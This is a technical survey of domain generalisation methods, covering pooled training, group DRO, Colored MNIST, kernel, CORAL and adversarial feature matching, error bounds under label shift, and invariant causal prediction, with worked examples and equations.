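# Domain generalisation by invariant features, risk extrapolation and causal matching: methods, assumptions and the benchmark record

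## The problem of predicting in a domain never seen in training

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it works on a source absent from the training data. The sources may be hospitals, cities, cameras or people with different handwriting. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but in practice they often don't. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light or weather, and medical systems that learn from one hospital's data and fail at others. The paper reviews about a decade of work in the field, including more than thirty published methods.

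A *domain*, sometimes called an environment, is a source or condition of data with its own joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. If the task is to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, each hospital is a domain. $P_e$ then describes which images occur at hospital $e$ and how often each kind of image is labelled as pneumonia. The developer has labelled examples from a few *training domains* but sees no data from the *test domain* until the finished model is used there.

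The *risk* of a model $f$ on domain $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong one prediction is. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate.

Many methods act on only one part of the model $f$, which can be written as $f = w \circ \phi$. The *feature map* $\phi$ turns an input into features (a list of numbers), and the *classifier* $w$ turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, $w$ is usually the last layer and $\phi$ is everything before it. A *stable feature* has the same relation to the label in every domain, while a *spurious feature* has a relation to the label that changes between domains. The green pasture behind most photographs of cows is a spurious feature.

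In the related problem of domain adaptation, the developer also has unlabelled inputs from the test domain, such as X-rays from the new hospital without the diagnoses. The developer can use these to see how the new images differ from the old ones and adjust the model accordingly. In domain generalisation, the developer has no data from the test domain, either for adjusting the model or for tuning the training settings. The lack of data for tuning matters a great deal when people compare methods.

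### Pooled training and group DRO

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, measures success by the worst case:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all domains that might occur, and the training domains $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ are a small part of it. He considers averaging over possible domains instead, but that would require assigning a probability to each one, and the sums would often be intractable. He also concedes that a domain that is hard for every model can dominate the maximum and hide real differences between models on the easier domains.

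The simplest thing to do with several training domains is to ignore the boundaries between them. *Pooled training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all $n$ training examples, whatever their domain:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \ell\big(f(x_i^e), y_i^e\big).$$

Pooled training gives more weight to domains with more examples ($n_e$). Although it was not designed for new domains, Arjovsky shows that it is essentially the best possible choice when the training and test domains are random draws from the same larger population, and the developer cares about average performance and knows nothing else about the problem. The result is asymptotic, though, and developers usually have only a handful of domains. They also tend to know something about how domains differ, which pooled training does not use.

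*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation over groups) aims at the worst case directly. It minimises the largest of the training risks:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(f) \;=\; \min_f \; \max_{\lambda_e \ge 0,\; \sum_e \lambda_e = 1} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \lambda_e R_e(f).$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and putting all the weight on that term reaches it. The right-hand side shows that group DRO protects against any test domain that is a mixture of the training domains. A model that does tolerably at a city hospital and at a rural one will do tolerably at a third hospital whose patients are a blend of the two. This guarantee does not cover domains that are not such mixtures. Arjovsky proves that, under mild technical conditions, a group DRO solution satisfies the first-order conditions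 for minimising some weighted average of the training risks. Group DRO is therefore closely related to pooled training with different weights on the domains, and he describes it as interpolating between training domains without extrapolating beyond them.

### How domains differ

Researchers sort the differences between domains by which part of the joint distribution moves.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, one clinic sees mostly older patients and another mostly younger ones, but a person of a given age and blood pressure has the same chance of heart disease at both.

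*Label shift* is a change in the proportions of the labels, $P(Y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. For example, flu is common in January and rare in July, but its symptoms are the same. A patient with a cough is therefore more likely to have flu in January, so $P(Y \mid X)$ changes too.

*Concept shift* is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between input and label. For example, a flat of a given size and age may be expensive in one city and cheap in another.

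Different kinds of distribution shift can occur together. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) note that many methods assume $P(Y \mid X)$ is fixed, and that this assumption is easily violated. When the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, they consider it more sensible to assume that $P(X \mid Y)$ is fixed and $P(Y)$ varies.

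Causal models describe such changes more precisely. A *structural causal model* lists, for every variable, the mechanism that produces its value from its direct causes and some random noise. An *intervention* changes one or more of those mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. On this view, the different domains are the same causal model under different interventions. Suppose smoking causes a lung disease and the disease causes a cough. A hospital that gives every patient a cough suppressant has intervened on the mechanism for coughing. The chance of disease given smoking does not change, so a model that predicts the disease from smoking still works there, but one that relies on the cough does not.

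### Why no method works for every test domain

For any model trained to answer yes or no, by any method, we can construct a test domain in which it is always wrong by taking inputs that were not in the training data and labelling each with the opposite of the model's answer. This is the idea behind the classical no-free-lunch theorem. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, explains that for every distribution on which a classifier does well there is an inverse one on which it does badly, and that averaged over all distributions, no classifier beats random guessing on points outside the training set. Ordinary supervised learning can ignore the inverse distribution because it assumes that test data resemble training data. In domain generalisation, nothing rules out the inverse distribution unless we specify which domains may occur.

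Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that limiting the model to a small class of candidate rules isn't enough to solve this problem. In their set-up, the true rule belongs to a known class, the labels contain no noise, and the learner sees every label in a region of inputs that grows step by step. They ask how many steps the learner needs before it has the right answer on all inputs, seen and unseen. If the input space is infinite and the class contains more than two rules, no single number of steps is enough for every order in which the regions might appear.

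A short argument makes the result plausible. Given any three yes-or-no rules, at least two must agree on each input, so if there are infinitely many inputs, some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many of them. If the regions come in an unlucky order, the learner sees a million of those inputs first, and even with perfect labels it cannot tell the two rules apart. Exact recovery is a severe standard, but Yang and colleagues add that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. A guarantee still needs an assumption that connects the observed region to the test region.

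Every method for domain generalisation makes an assumption about $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, the set of all possible domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) lists several from earlier theory, including that the domains resemble each other, perhaps after a learned transformation, or that each test domain is a mixture of the training domains. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proves a negative result for unrestricted domains, but gives a guarantee for linear predictors if the inputs of each class follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, up to scale, in every domain. Causal approaches restrict the interventions that can produce a new domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) allows almost any change to variables other than the label, but requires the label's average dependence on its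 direct causes to stay the same, because arbitrary changes to the label's own mechanism would make prediction impossible.

An assumption can be too strong to hold in real problems or too weak to be useful. Arjovsky gives an example of a weak one, which is that the test distribution lies close to a single training distribution. Close here means that the two assign similar probabilities to the same examples (technically, a small f-divergence). For classification, ranking models by their worst-case risk over all such test distributions gives the same order as ranking them by their training risk, so no method can improve on pooled training. The assumption permits shifts in every direction, so it gives no basis for choosing which ones to prepare for.

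Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that such assumptions are untestable, since testing them would require data from unseen domains. They compare them to scientific theories, which can survive attempts at refutation but can never be proven.

### Colored MNIST

The standard illustration of how pooled training goes wrong is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The task is to separate low digits (0 to 4), labelled 0, from high digits (5 to 9), labelled 1. They flip a random 25% of the labels, so the shape of the digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time. They then colour each image red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour for 20% of images in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

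| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Training average | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Error when predicting from colour | 20% | 10% | 15% | 90% |
| Error when predicting from shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Colour predicts the label with fewer errors than shape in both training domains, so a method that minimises the average training error will rely on colour and misclassify 90% of the test images. Using both features doesn't prevent this, because when colour and shape point to different labels in the pooled training data, colour is right about 65% of the time (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75). The best decision on the training data is therefore to follow colour on every image, and shape affects only how confident the model should be.

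Group DRO fails for the same reason. A classifier that uses colour has a worst-domain training error of 20%, compared with 25% for one that uses shape, so Group DRO also selects colour. Colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time in any mixture of the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain.

The experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. Arjovsky and colleagues found that pooled training scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, where random guessing would score 50%. The training score is above the 85% that colour allows, presumably because the network memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. The same training on greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test domain, so the network could learn the shapes once the colour was removed. Krueger and colleagues measured 22.3% for group DRO. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who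 chose training settings using only held-out data from the training domains, got 10.0% for both pooled training and group DRO, exactly what a pure colour rule would score.

In causal terms, the shape produces the label, the label produces the colour, and the domains differ by an intervention on the colouring step, which results in a concept shift. If the two labels are treated as equally common, which they nearly are, a red image of a high digit has label 1 with probability 92% in the first training domain, 96% in the second and 25% in the test domain. No single estimate based on the whole image can match all three probabilities, but the probability of label 1 given the shape alone is 75% in every domain.

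The lowest achievable worst-case error is 25% if colour may agree with the label anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. When colour agrees with the label exactly half the time, it carries no information, and every model errs on at least 25% of the images. A lower error is possible in the test domain, where somebody who knew that the colours had switched could predict the opposite of what colour indicated in training and be wrong only 10% of the time.

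More data from the same two training domains would not help with Colored MNIST, because the spurious feature, colour, predicts the label better than the digit's shape does in both domains. The usual cow example is less severe. A network trained on photographs in which 80% or 90% of the cows stand on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. But the animal's shape fully determines the label and the grass does not, so, as Arjovsky observes, a network trained on the pooled data would come to rely on shape if the photographs were numerous and varied enough. The failure in that example comes from limited data and from networks with so many parameters that they can fit the data in many ways.

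The one clue in the training data is that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Shuffling the two domains together loses this information, so domain generalisation methods keep them separate during training to use it.

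## 2011 to 2019: making features look alike across domains

The earliest methods that kept the training domains separate worked on the distribution of the inputs, which a developer can compare across domains without labels. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), Blanchard, Lee and Scott posed the problem for flow cytometry, which measures physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can use the data to diagnose leukaemia, someone has to pick out the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, by drawing lines and polygons on scatter plots. Each patient is a domain, because the same type of cell gives somewhat different readings in different people. The aim is to use past patients' cells, which experts have labelled, to label a new patient's cells automatically.

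Their predictor takes two inputs, the cell $x$ and the whole unlabelled sample of cells from the same patient. It can therefore learn how the decision rule should move when a patient's readings are unusually high or low. The prediction is a weighted vote of the training cells:

$$f(P, x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, y_{ij}\; k_P(P_i, P)\; k_X(x_{ij}, x).$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the label of cell $j$ from patient $i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is a weight learned in training. The functions $k_X$ and $k_P$ are *kernels*, which measure similarity. A training cell has more influence if it resembles the new cell and its patient's distribution $P_i$ resembles the new patient's distribution $P$. Setting $k_P$ to 1 for every pair of patients gives pooled training.

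With 10 patients for training and 25 for testing, the new method did only slightly better than pooled training, misclassifying 2.29% of test cells compared with 2.32%. The theory is more substantial. If the domains are drawn independently from one population of domains, then as the numbers of domains and examples grow, the method's error approaches the lowest that any predictor of this form can achieve. That best predictor does as well as one fitted to the new patient's labels if the distribution of inputs determines $P(Y \mid X)$. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the manual procedure already relies on this assumption, since the expert labels the cells by looking only at the unlabelled plot.

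The method needs a sample from the test domain before it can predict, which the stricter definition of domain generalisation rules out. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) therefore places it between domain adaptation and domain generalisation. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), a longer version of the work, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues contrast it with methods that transform the data until the domains match. They regard the two approaches as complementary, because theirs adapts the classifier to each domain while the other methods try to remove the differences between domains.

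### Kernel feature matching

The second idea became dominant. In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf proposed Domain-Invariant Component Analysis (DICA), which finds a single transformation of the inputs that makes the training domains look alike. A developer can then train one ordinary classifier on the transformed data and use it on new patients without retraining.

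To compare whole distributions, DICA represents each one by its *mean embedding*,

$$\mu_P(\cdot) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[k(x, \cdot)\big],$$

a function that gives, for any point, its average similarity to examples from $P$. For some kernels, including the common Gaussian kernel $k(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, two different distributions never have the same mean embedding. The *distributional variance* of $N$ domains is the average squared distance of their embeddings from the overall mean $\bar\mu$:

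$$\mathbb{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\mu_{P_i} - \bar\mu\big\|^2.$$

With a kernel of this type, it is zero only if all the domains have the same distribution.

Minimising the distributional variance alone would be useless, since a transformation that sends every input to the same point makes all domains identical but destroys all information about the label. DICA therefore also tries to make $Y$ independent of $X$ given the transformed input $B(X)$, so that the original input adds no information about the label beyond what $B(X)$ contains. To do this, it keeps the directions in which the average input differs most between labels. For example, lymphocytes tend to have high readings for the protein CD45, so a direction that tracks CD45 is worth keeping. The final objective is the variation associated with the label, divided by the sum of the distributional variance and the size of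 the transformation. Its solution is a set of eigenvectors, which a computer can find directly.

Muandet and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between training error and expected error on new domains. The bound grows with both the distributional variance left after the transformation and the transformation's complexity, so removing every difference between domains can raise the bound if it requires a more complex transformation. They had no rigorous proof that the part of the objective meant to preserve the label's relation to the input lowers training error.

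DICA's gains in experiments were modest. One experiment used blood samples from 30 transplant patients and held out each patient in turn. DICA raised the average accuracy of a pooled classifier from 92.0% to 92.7%, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points. Adding DICA to a classifier that used similarity between patients, as in Blanchard's method, raised accuracy from 93.2% to 94.8%. In another test with only 100 cells from each of 10 training patients, DICA did slightly worse than the raw inputs. When the task was to predict Parkinson's symptom scores from voice recordings, DICA had the lowest average error, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

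DICA assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in every domain or changes smoothly with $P(X)$. Differences in $P(X)$ matter even if $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same, because a model too simple to represent the true relation has to approximate it. Its best approximation is most accurate where the training inputs are common, and may be poor where the test inputs are common. Muandet and colleagues consider DICA's assumption reasonable for their two applications but say that it fails in many others.

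### Three ways to measure the mismatch

Neural networks made it possible to learn the feature map $\phi$ and the classifier $w$ together. Most feature-matching methods for networks fit one template:

$$\min_{\phi,\, w}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(w \circ \phi) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{e < e'} D\big(P_e^{\phi},\, P_{e'}^{\phi}\big).$$

$P_e^{\phi}$ is the distribution of the features $\phi(X)$ in domain $e$, and $D$ measures how far apart two such distributions are. The *penalty weight* $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and bringing the distributions together. If $D$ is zero for every pair of training domains, $\phi$ is an *invariant representation* on those domains. Several of these methods come from domain adaptation, which compares training data with unlabelled test data, whereas domain generalisation compares training domains with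 each other.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** is the distance between two mean embeddings. Its square expands into three averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') + \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,u),$$

where $z, z'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $u, u'$ are independent draws from $Q$. At each training step, the computer takes a batch of examples from each domain and computes their features. It then averages the similarity of pairs within the first domain, pairs within the second, and pairs that cross from one to the other. If the features have the same distribution, crossing pairs are as similar on average as pairs from within one domain, and the terms cancel. If each domain's features sit in a tight cluster far from the other's, a Gaussian kernel gives about 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The distributional variance in DICA is the same idea for many domains, and with two domains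 it equals a quarter of the squared MMD.

The kernel determines which differences between distributions MMD can detect. With the plain inner product as the kernel, MMD compares only the means. With a Gaussian kernel, it can in principle detect any difference, but in practice this depends on the width $\sigma$, because almost all pairs of points look dissimilar when $\sigma$ is very small and all pairs look similar when it is very large.

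**CORAL**, short for correlation alignment, compares covariances, which describe how much each feature varies and which features vary together. *Deep CORAL* (2016) defines the penalty for two domains as

$$D_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\big\|C_1 - C_2\big\|_F^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two $d \times d$ covariance matrices, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Versions for domain generalisation often add the squared distance between the feature means, because two domains can have equal covariances around different centres. CORAL needs no kernel width and no extra network. However, as *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges, it captures only second-order statistics. A feature that is always $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard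 bell curve, so CORAL treats the two as identical.

**Domain-adversarial training (DANN)**, which *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes, has no fixed formula for the distance. It trains a second classifier, the *domain discriminator* $g$, to tell from the features which domain an example came from. If even a good discriminator can only guess, the features are alike. With $L_{\text{dom}}$ for the discriminator's loss, the objective is

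$$\min_{\phi,\, w}\;\max_{g}\;\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(w\circ\phi) \;-\; \lambda\, L_{\text{dom}}(g \circ \phi).$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to make $L_{\text{dom}}$ as small as possible, and the feature map to keep the label loss low while making $L_{\text{dom}}$ large. A *gradient reversal layer* between the feature map and the discriminator lets ordinary training software do both in one pass. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-1$ on the way back, so the feature map is updated to make the domain harder for the discriminator to identify. The label classifier's gradient reaches the feature map without reversal. The aim is a saddle point, where neither side can improve its objective by changing only its own parameters.

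DANN can detect differences that CORAL misses, since a flexible discriminator isn't limited to covariances. But a discriminator that is too small or has had too little training may fail to separate domains whose features differ, and DANN then underestimates the distance between them.

### Matching within each class

All three distances can compare the features of whole domains without using the labels. *Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2021) explains that matching the overall feature distribution is enough to match the distribution within each class if $P(Y)$ and $P(Y \mid \phi(X))$ are the same in every domain. This follows from Bayes' rule.

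Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, argue that $P(Y \mid X)$ often changes across domains. If the input causes the label, $P(X)$ can change while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. But in many recognition tasks, the label causes the input. Their example is face recognition, where the label is the person, the input is the image, and each camera angle is a domain. Changing the angle changes the distribution of images of each person, $P(X \mid Y)$, and therefore usually changes both $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$.

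Colored MNIST shows how matching the overall distribution of features can fail. The two labels are almost equally common, so about half the images are red in both training domains and in the test domain. A feature map that keeps only the colour therefore gives almost the same feature distribution in every domain, and the penalties described above would not rule it out. Within each class, the share of red images differs between the two training domains, but the share of high digits does not. A method that matches features within each class would therefore penalise colour but not shape.

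The method of Li and colleagues does this with two penalties. For every class $c$, it computes the mean embedding $\mu_{e,c}$ in each of the $m$ training domains and measures how far these lie from their average $\bar\mu_c$:

$$\Psi = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} \big\|\mu_{e,c} - \bar\mu_c\big\|^2.$$

A class may have few examples in some domains, and matching such small samples can easily fit noise. The method therefore adds another penalty that pools all of a domain's examples, reweighted so that every class has the same share. Without the reweighting, domains with different class proportions would look different even if each class looked the same everywhere. A further term in the objective keeps the classes apart so that the features remain useful for prediction.

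The adversarial counterpart is conditional DANN (C-DANN). *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes it as having one domain discriminator for each class and one more for the reweighted data. Each class discriminator is trained to identify the domain from the features of that class alone, and the feature map is trained to prevent this.

Methods that match features within each class need labels in every domain they match. This is a serious obstacle in domain adaptation, where developers have to guess the test labels, but not in domain generalisation. Later work on inputs that share the same cause used counter-examples to show that matching within classes does not guarantee stable features.

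### The error bound behind feature matching

The usual theoretical argument for feature matching is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2010) on a model's error in a new domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it for one labelled source domain $S$ and one target domain $T$. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, it is

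$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) \;+\; d(S,T) \;+\; \lambda^*.$$

$R_S(h)$ is the error of the classifier $h$ on the source domain, which training reduces directly.

The term $d(S,T)$ measures the difference between the two input distributions, as far as the available classifiers can detect it. Any two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and $d(S,T)$ is the largest difference between these fractions over all such pairs. (Ben-David and colleagues define the distance as twice this amount and halve it in the bound.) Estimating it requires inputs from both domains but no labels.

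$\lambda^*$ is the smallest possible sum of a single classifier's errors on the two domains, $\min_{h'} [R_S(h') + R_T(h')]$. If no classifier in the class does well on both domains, $\lambda^*$ is large and the bound does not guarantee low error on the target domain.

Let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda^*$. The error of $h$ on the target is at most the error of $h^*$ there plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree there. That rate is at most $d(S,T)$ higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. The rate on the source is at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$, because at least one of the two must be wrong wherever they disagree. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

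When the classifier works on learned features, all three terms depend on the feature map. Training reduces the first and matching reduces the second, but neither controls the third. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, each input is a single number. In the source domain, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are positive. In the target domain, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are positive. The rule "positive between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda^* = 0$.

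Now suppose the feature map adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match perfectly. But the positives are in the upper half of that range for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any label a classifier assigns to a point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always sum to 100% and $\lambda^*$ has risen from 0 to 1. The feature map has turned a covariate shift into a concept shift, and a classifier with no errors on the source is now wrong on every target input.

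Unsupervised domain adaptation would not reveal this, because $\lambda^*$ involves labels from the target domain. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls a closely related term the adaptability error and notes that it is intractable in practice for this reason. In domain generalisation, the developer has no test inputs and so can't estimate $d(S,T)$ either. Matching reduces the distances between training domains, and its value for the test domain depends on whether the remaining differences are of the same kind. However, if both domains in this example were in the training set, their labels would expose the flipped features.

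In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested whether the theory predicts real errors. They trained many models by pooled training on three domain generalisation datasets and compared the quantities in the theory with the models' errors on unseen domains. The theory did not tightly explain the results. Some measures without such theoretical support predicted error better, including MMD and the uncertainty of the model's predictions. This supports using MMD as a warning sign, but it does not show that adding MMD to the training objective would reduce error. A network can lower an MMD penalty in ways unrelated to the reason MMD was correlated with error in models trained without the penalty.

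### When the domains have different label shares

The example with flipped labels is artificial, but Zhao and colleagues also raised an objection that applies whenever the classes are more common in one domain than in another. Suppose 50% of the X-rays at one hospital show pneumonia and 80% at another, and the features have exactly the same distribution at both. The classifier sees nothing but the features, so it must answer "pneumonia" for the same share $q$ of X-rays at each hospital. If the true share is $p$, at least $|q - p|$ of the answers are wrong. The two error rates therefore satisfy

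$$R_1 + R_2 \;\ge\; |q - 0.5| + |q - 0.8| \;\ge\; 0.3.$$

The error rates in the two domains sum to at least 30 percentage points (for example, 0 and 30, or 15 and 15), even if the original images would have allowed a perfect diagnosis. If the feature distributions don't match exactly, this minimum falls by at most the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions.

The theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove has a different form. When the label distributions are further apart than the feature distributions,

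$$R_S + R_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}\big(P_S^Y, P_T^Y\big) - d_{JS}\big(P_S^{\phi}, P_T^{\phi}\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $P^Y$ is the distribution of the labels and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. For the two hospitals and perfectly matched features, it gives a minimum of only 3.7 points, so the direct count is much the stronger argument here. Both arguments give a minimum of zero when the label shares agree. Yet the flipped-label example has equal shares and errors that sum to 100%, so equal shares are no guarantee of safety.

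Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect by training DANN on three collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose label shares differ. In the four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline would be expected if matching forces errors, but the experiment does not rule out other causes, such as features of different digits coming to overlap. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) makes the strong claim that methods which match features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ.

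In domain generalisation, some of this harm is visible during training. If the training hospitals have different shares of pneumonia, matching their features raises the average training risk, and $\lambda$ controls by how much. A small $\lambda$ limits the harm but leaves more of the differences between domains in place.

Class-conditional matching removes this conflict because it requires only that the features of pneumonia images have the same distribution at both hospitals, and that those of healthy images do too. The overall distributions can then differ with the label shares. A feature that was always 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise would satisfy this condition and allow zero error at both hospitals, but overall matching would rule it out.

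The label shares still affect the best decision when the features are imperfect. Suppose that in every hospital, a feature agrees with the true diagnosis for 90% of patients in each class. A positive feature then means a 90% chance of disease where half the patients have pneumonia, but only a 32% chance where 5% have it, so "healthy" is the better prediction in the second case. A classifier that follows the feature is wrong for 10% of patients there, while one that always predicts "healthy" is wrong for 5%. Li and colleagues accordingly claim that the joint distribution of features and labels carries over to the test domain only if that domain has the same label shares as the pooled training data. They add that the loss is usually small if the features are closely related to the label. In this example, that is true for moderate changes in the label shares but not for large ones.

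### Shifts in both the label shares and the classes

Later work in this line tries to handle both changes together. The variational method of 2021 matches features within classes and also corrects the prediction for the share of each label. A developer can count those shares in each training domain but has to assume something about them in the test domain.

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, a preprint, derive a bound with a separate term for each kind of change. They hold out one training domain $i$ and compare its risk with the risk on the others combined, which the subscript $-i$ denotes:

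$$R_i \;\le\; R_{-i} \;+\; \sum_c \big|\pi_i(c) - \pi_{-i}(c)\big|\, R_{-i,c} \;+\; L\sum_c \pi_i(c)\, W_1\big(P_{i,c},\, P_{-i,c}\big).$$

$\pi(c)$ is the share of class $c$, $R_{-i,c}$ is the risk on that class in the other domains, and $P_{i,c}$ is the distribution of its features in domain $i$. The middle term accounts for different label shares. If the model errs on 5% of healthy images and 20% of pneumonia images, and the shares move by 30 points, this term is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 7.5 points. It shrinks as the model becomes more accurate on every class, even if the shares remain different. The last term accounts for classes that look different across domains. $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the features of one distribution must move to match the other, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the features move.

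Yeom and colleagues' training method, RC-ALIGN, combines the usual classification loss with a loss that pulls each example's features towards the average features of its class in other domains. It repeatedly holds out one training domain to stand in for an unseen one, updates the model on the rest, and checks the result on the held-out domain. They report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on data where some classes are rare in some domains.

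The link between the bound and the training loss is weak. The bound limits the total distance between matching classes to the alignment loss plus two further terms, one of which is the diameter of the feature space. No two distributions in that space can be further apart than its diameter, so the inequality would hold whether or not training reduced the alignment loss. The case for that loss therefore rests on the experiments. For an unseen test domain, the bound also includes its distance from a mixture of the training domains, which cannot be measured from the training data.

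## 2016 to 2019: looking for a predictor that is right in every domain

Feature matching compares how often each feature value occurs in each domain, while the next line of work compared how the label depends on that value. In the earlier example, patients at the two clinics differ in age but have the same chance of heart disease at any given age. Overall matching penalises age as a feature, and so does matching within classes, because the heart patients at one clinic are older than those at the other. Yet age is a stable feature, and a model that uses it works at both clinics.

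The new condition on the feature map $\phi$ is that, for any two domains $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \phi(X)=h] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y \mid \phi(X)=h].$$

For a yes-or-no label, this expectation is the probability of "yes". A predictor built on such features is an *invariant predictor*. The features may be common in one domain and rare in another.

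Arjovsky gives a simple bound that shows why this is worth having. Suppose that for every feature value, the expected loss in a training domain is at most $\delta_{\text{err}}$, and that the label's distribution given the features differs between any two possible domains by at most $\delta_{\text{inv}}$ (in total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability). If a single loss never exceeds $C$, then

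$$R_{\text{test}} \le \delta_{\text{err}} + C\,\delta_{\text{inv}}.$$

For the shape of the digit in Colored MNIST, $\delta_{\text{err}}$ is 0.25 and $\delta_{\text{inv}}$ is 0, so the error is at most 25% in every domain. A developer can estimate $\delta_{\text{err}}$ from training data, but $\delta_{\text{inv}}$ covers unseen domains. Any guarantee therefore depends on whether invariance in a few training domains carries over to the rest.

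### Invariant causal prediction

The idea came from causal inference, where the aim is to find out which variables cause an outcome. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which appeared in a statistics journal the following year, assume that in every domain

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e,$$

with the same intercept $\mu$, the same weights $\gamma^*$ and the same distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$. The noise must also be independent of the inputs with non-zero weights, a set they call $S^*$. The inputs may have any distribution. In a linear structural causal model, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption as long as no intervention acts on $Y$ itself and no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables the interventions changed.

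The method searches for $S^*$ as follows:

1. Choose a subset $S$ of the inputs and fit one linear regression of $Y$ on $S$ to the pooled data.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the actual values of $Y$ minus the predicted ones. Reject $S$ if their mean or variance in any domain differs from that in the other domains by more than chance would explain, at a significance level $\alpha$.
3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one, and report only the variables that belong to all the subsets that survive.

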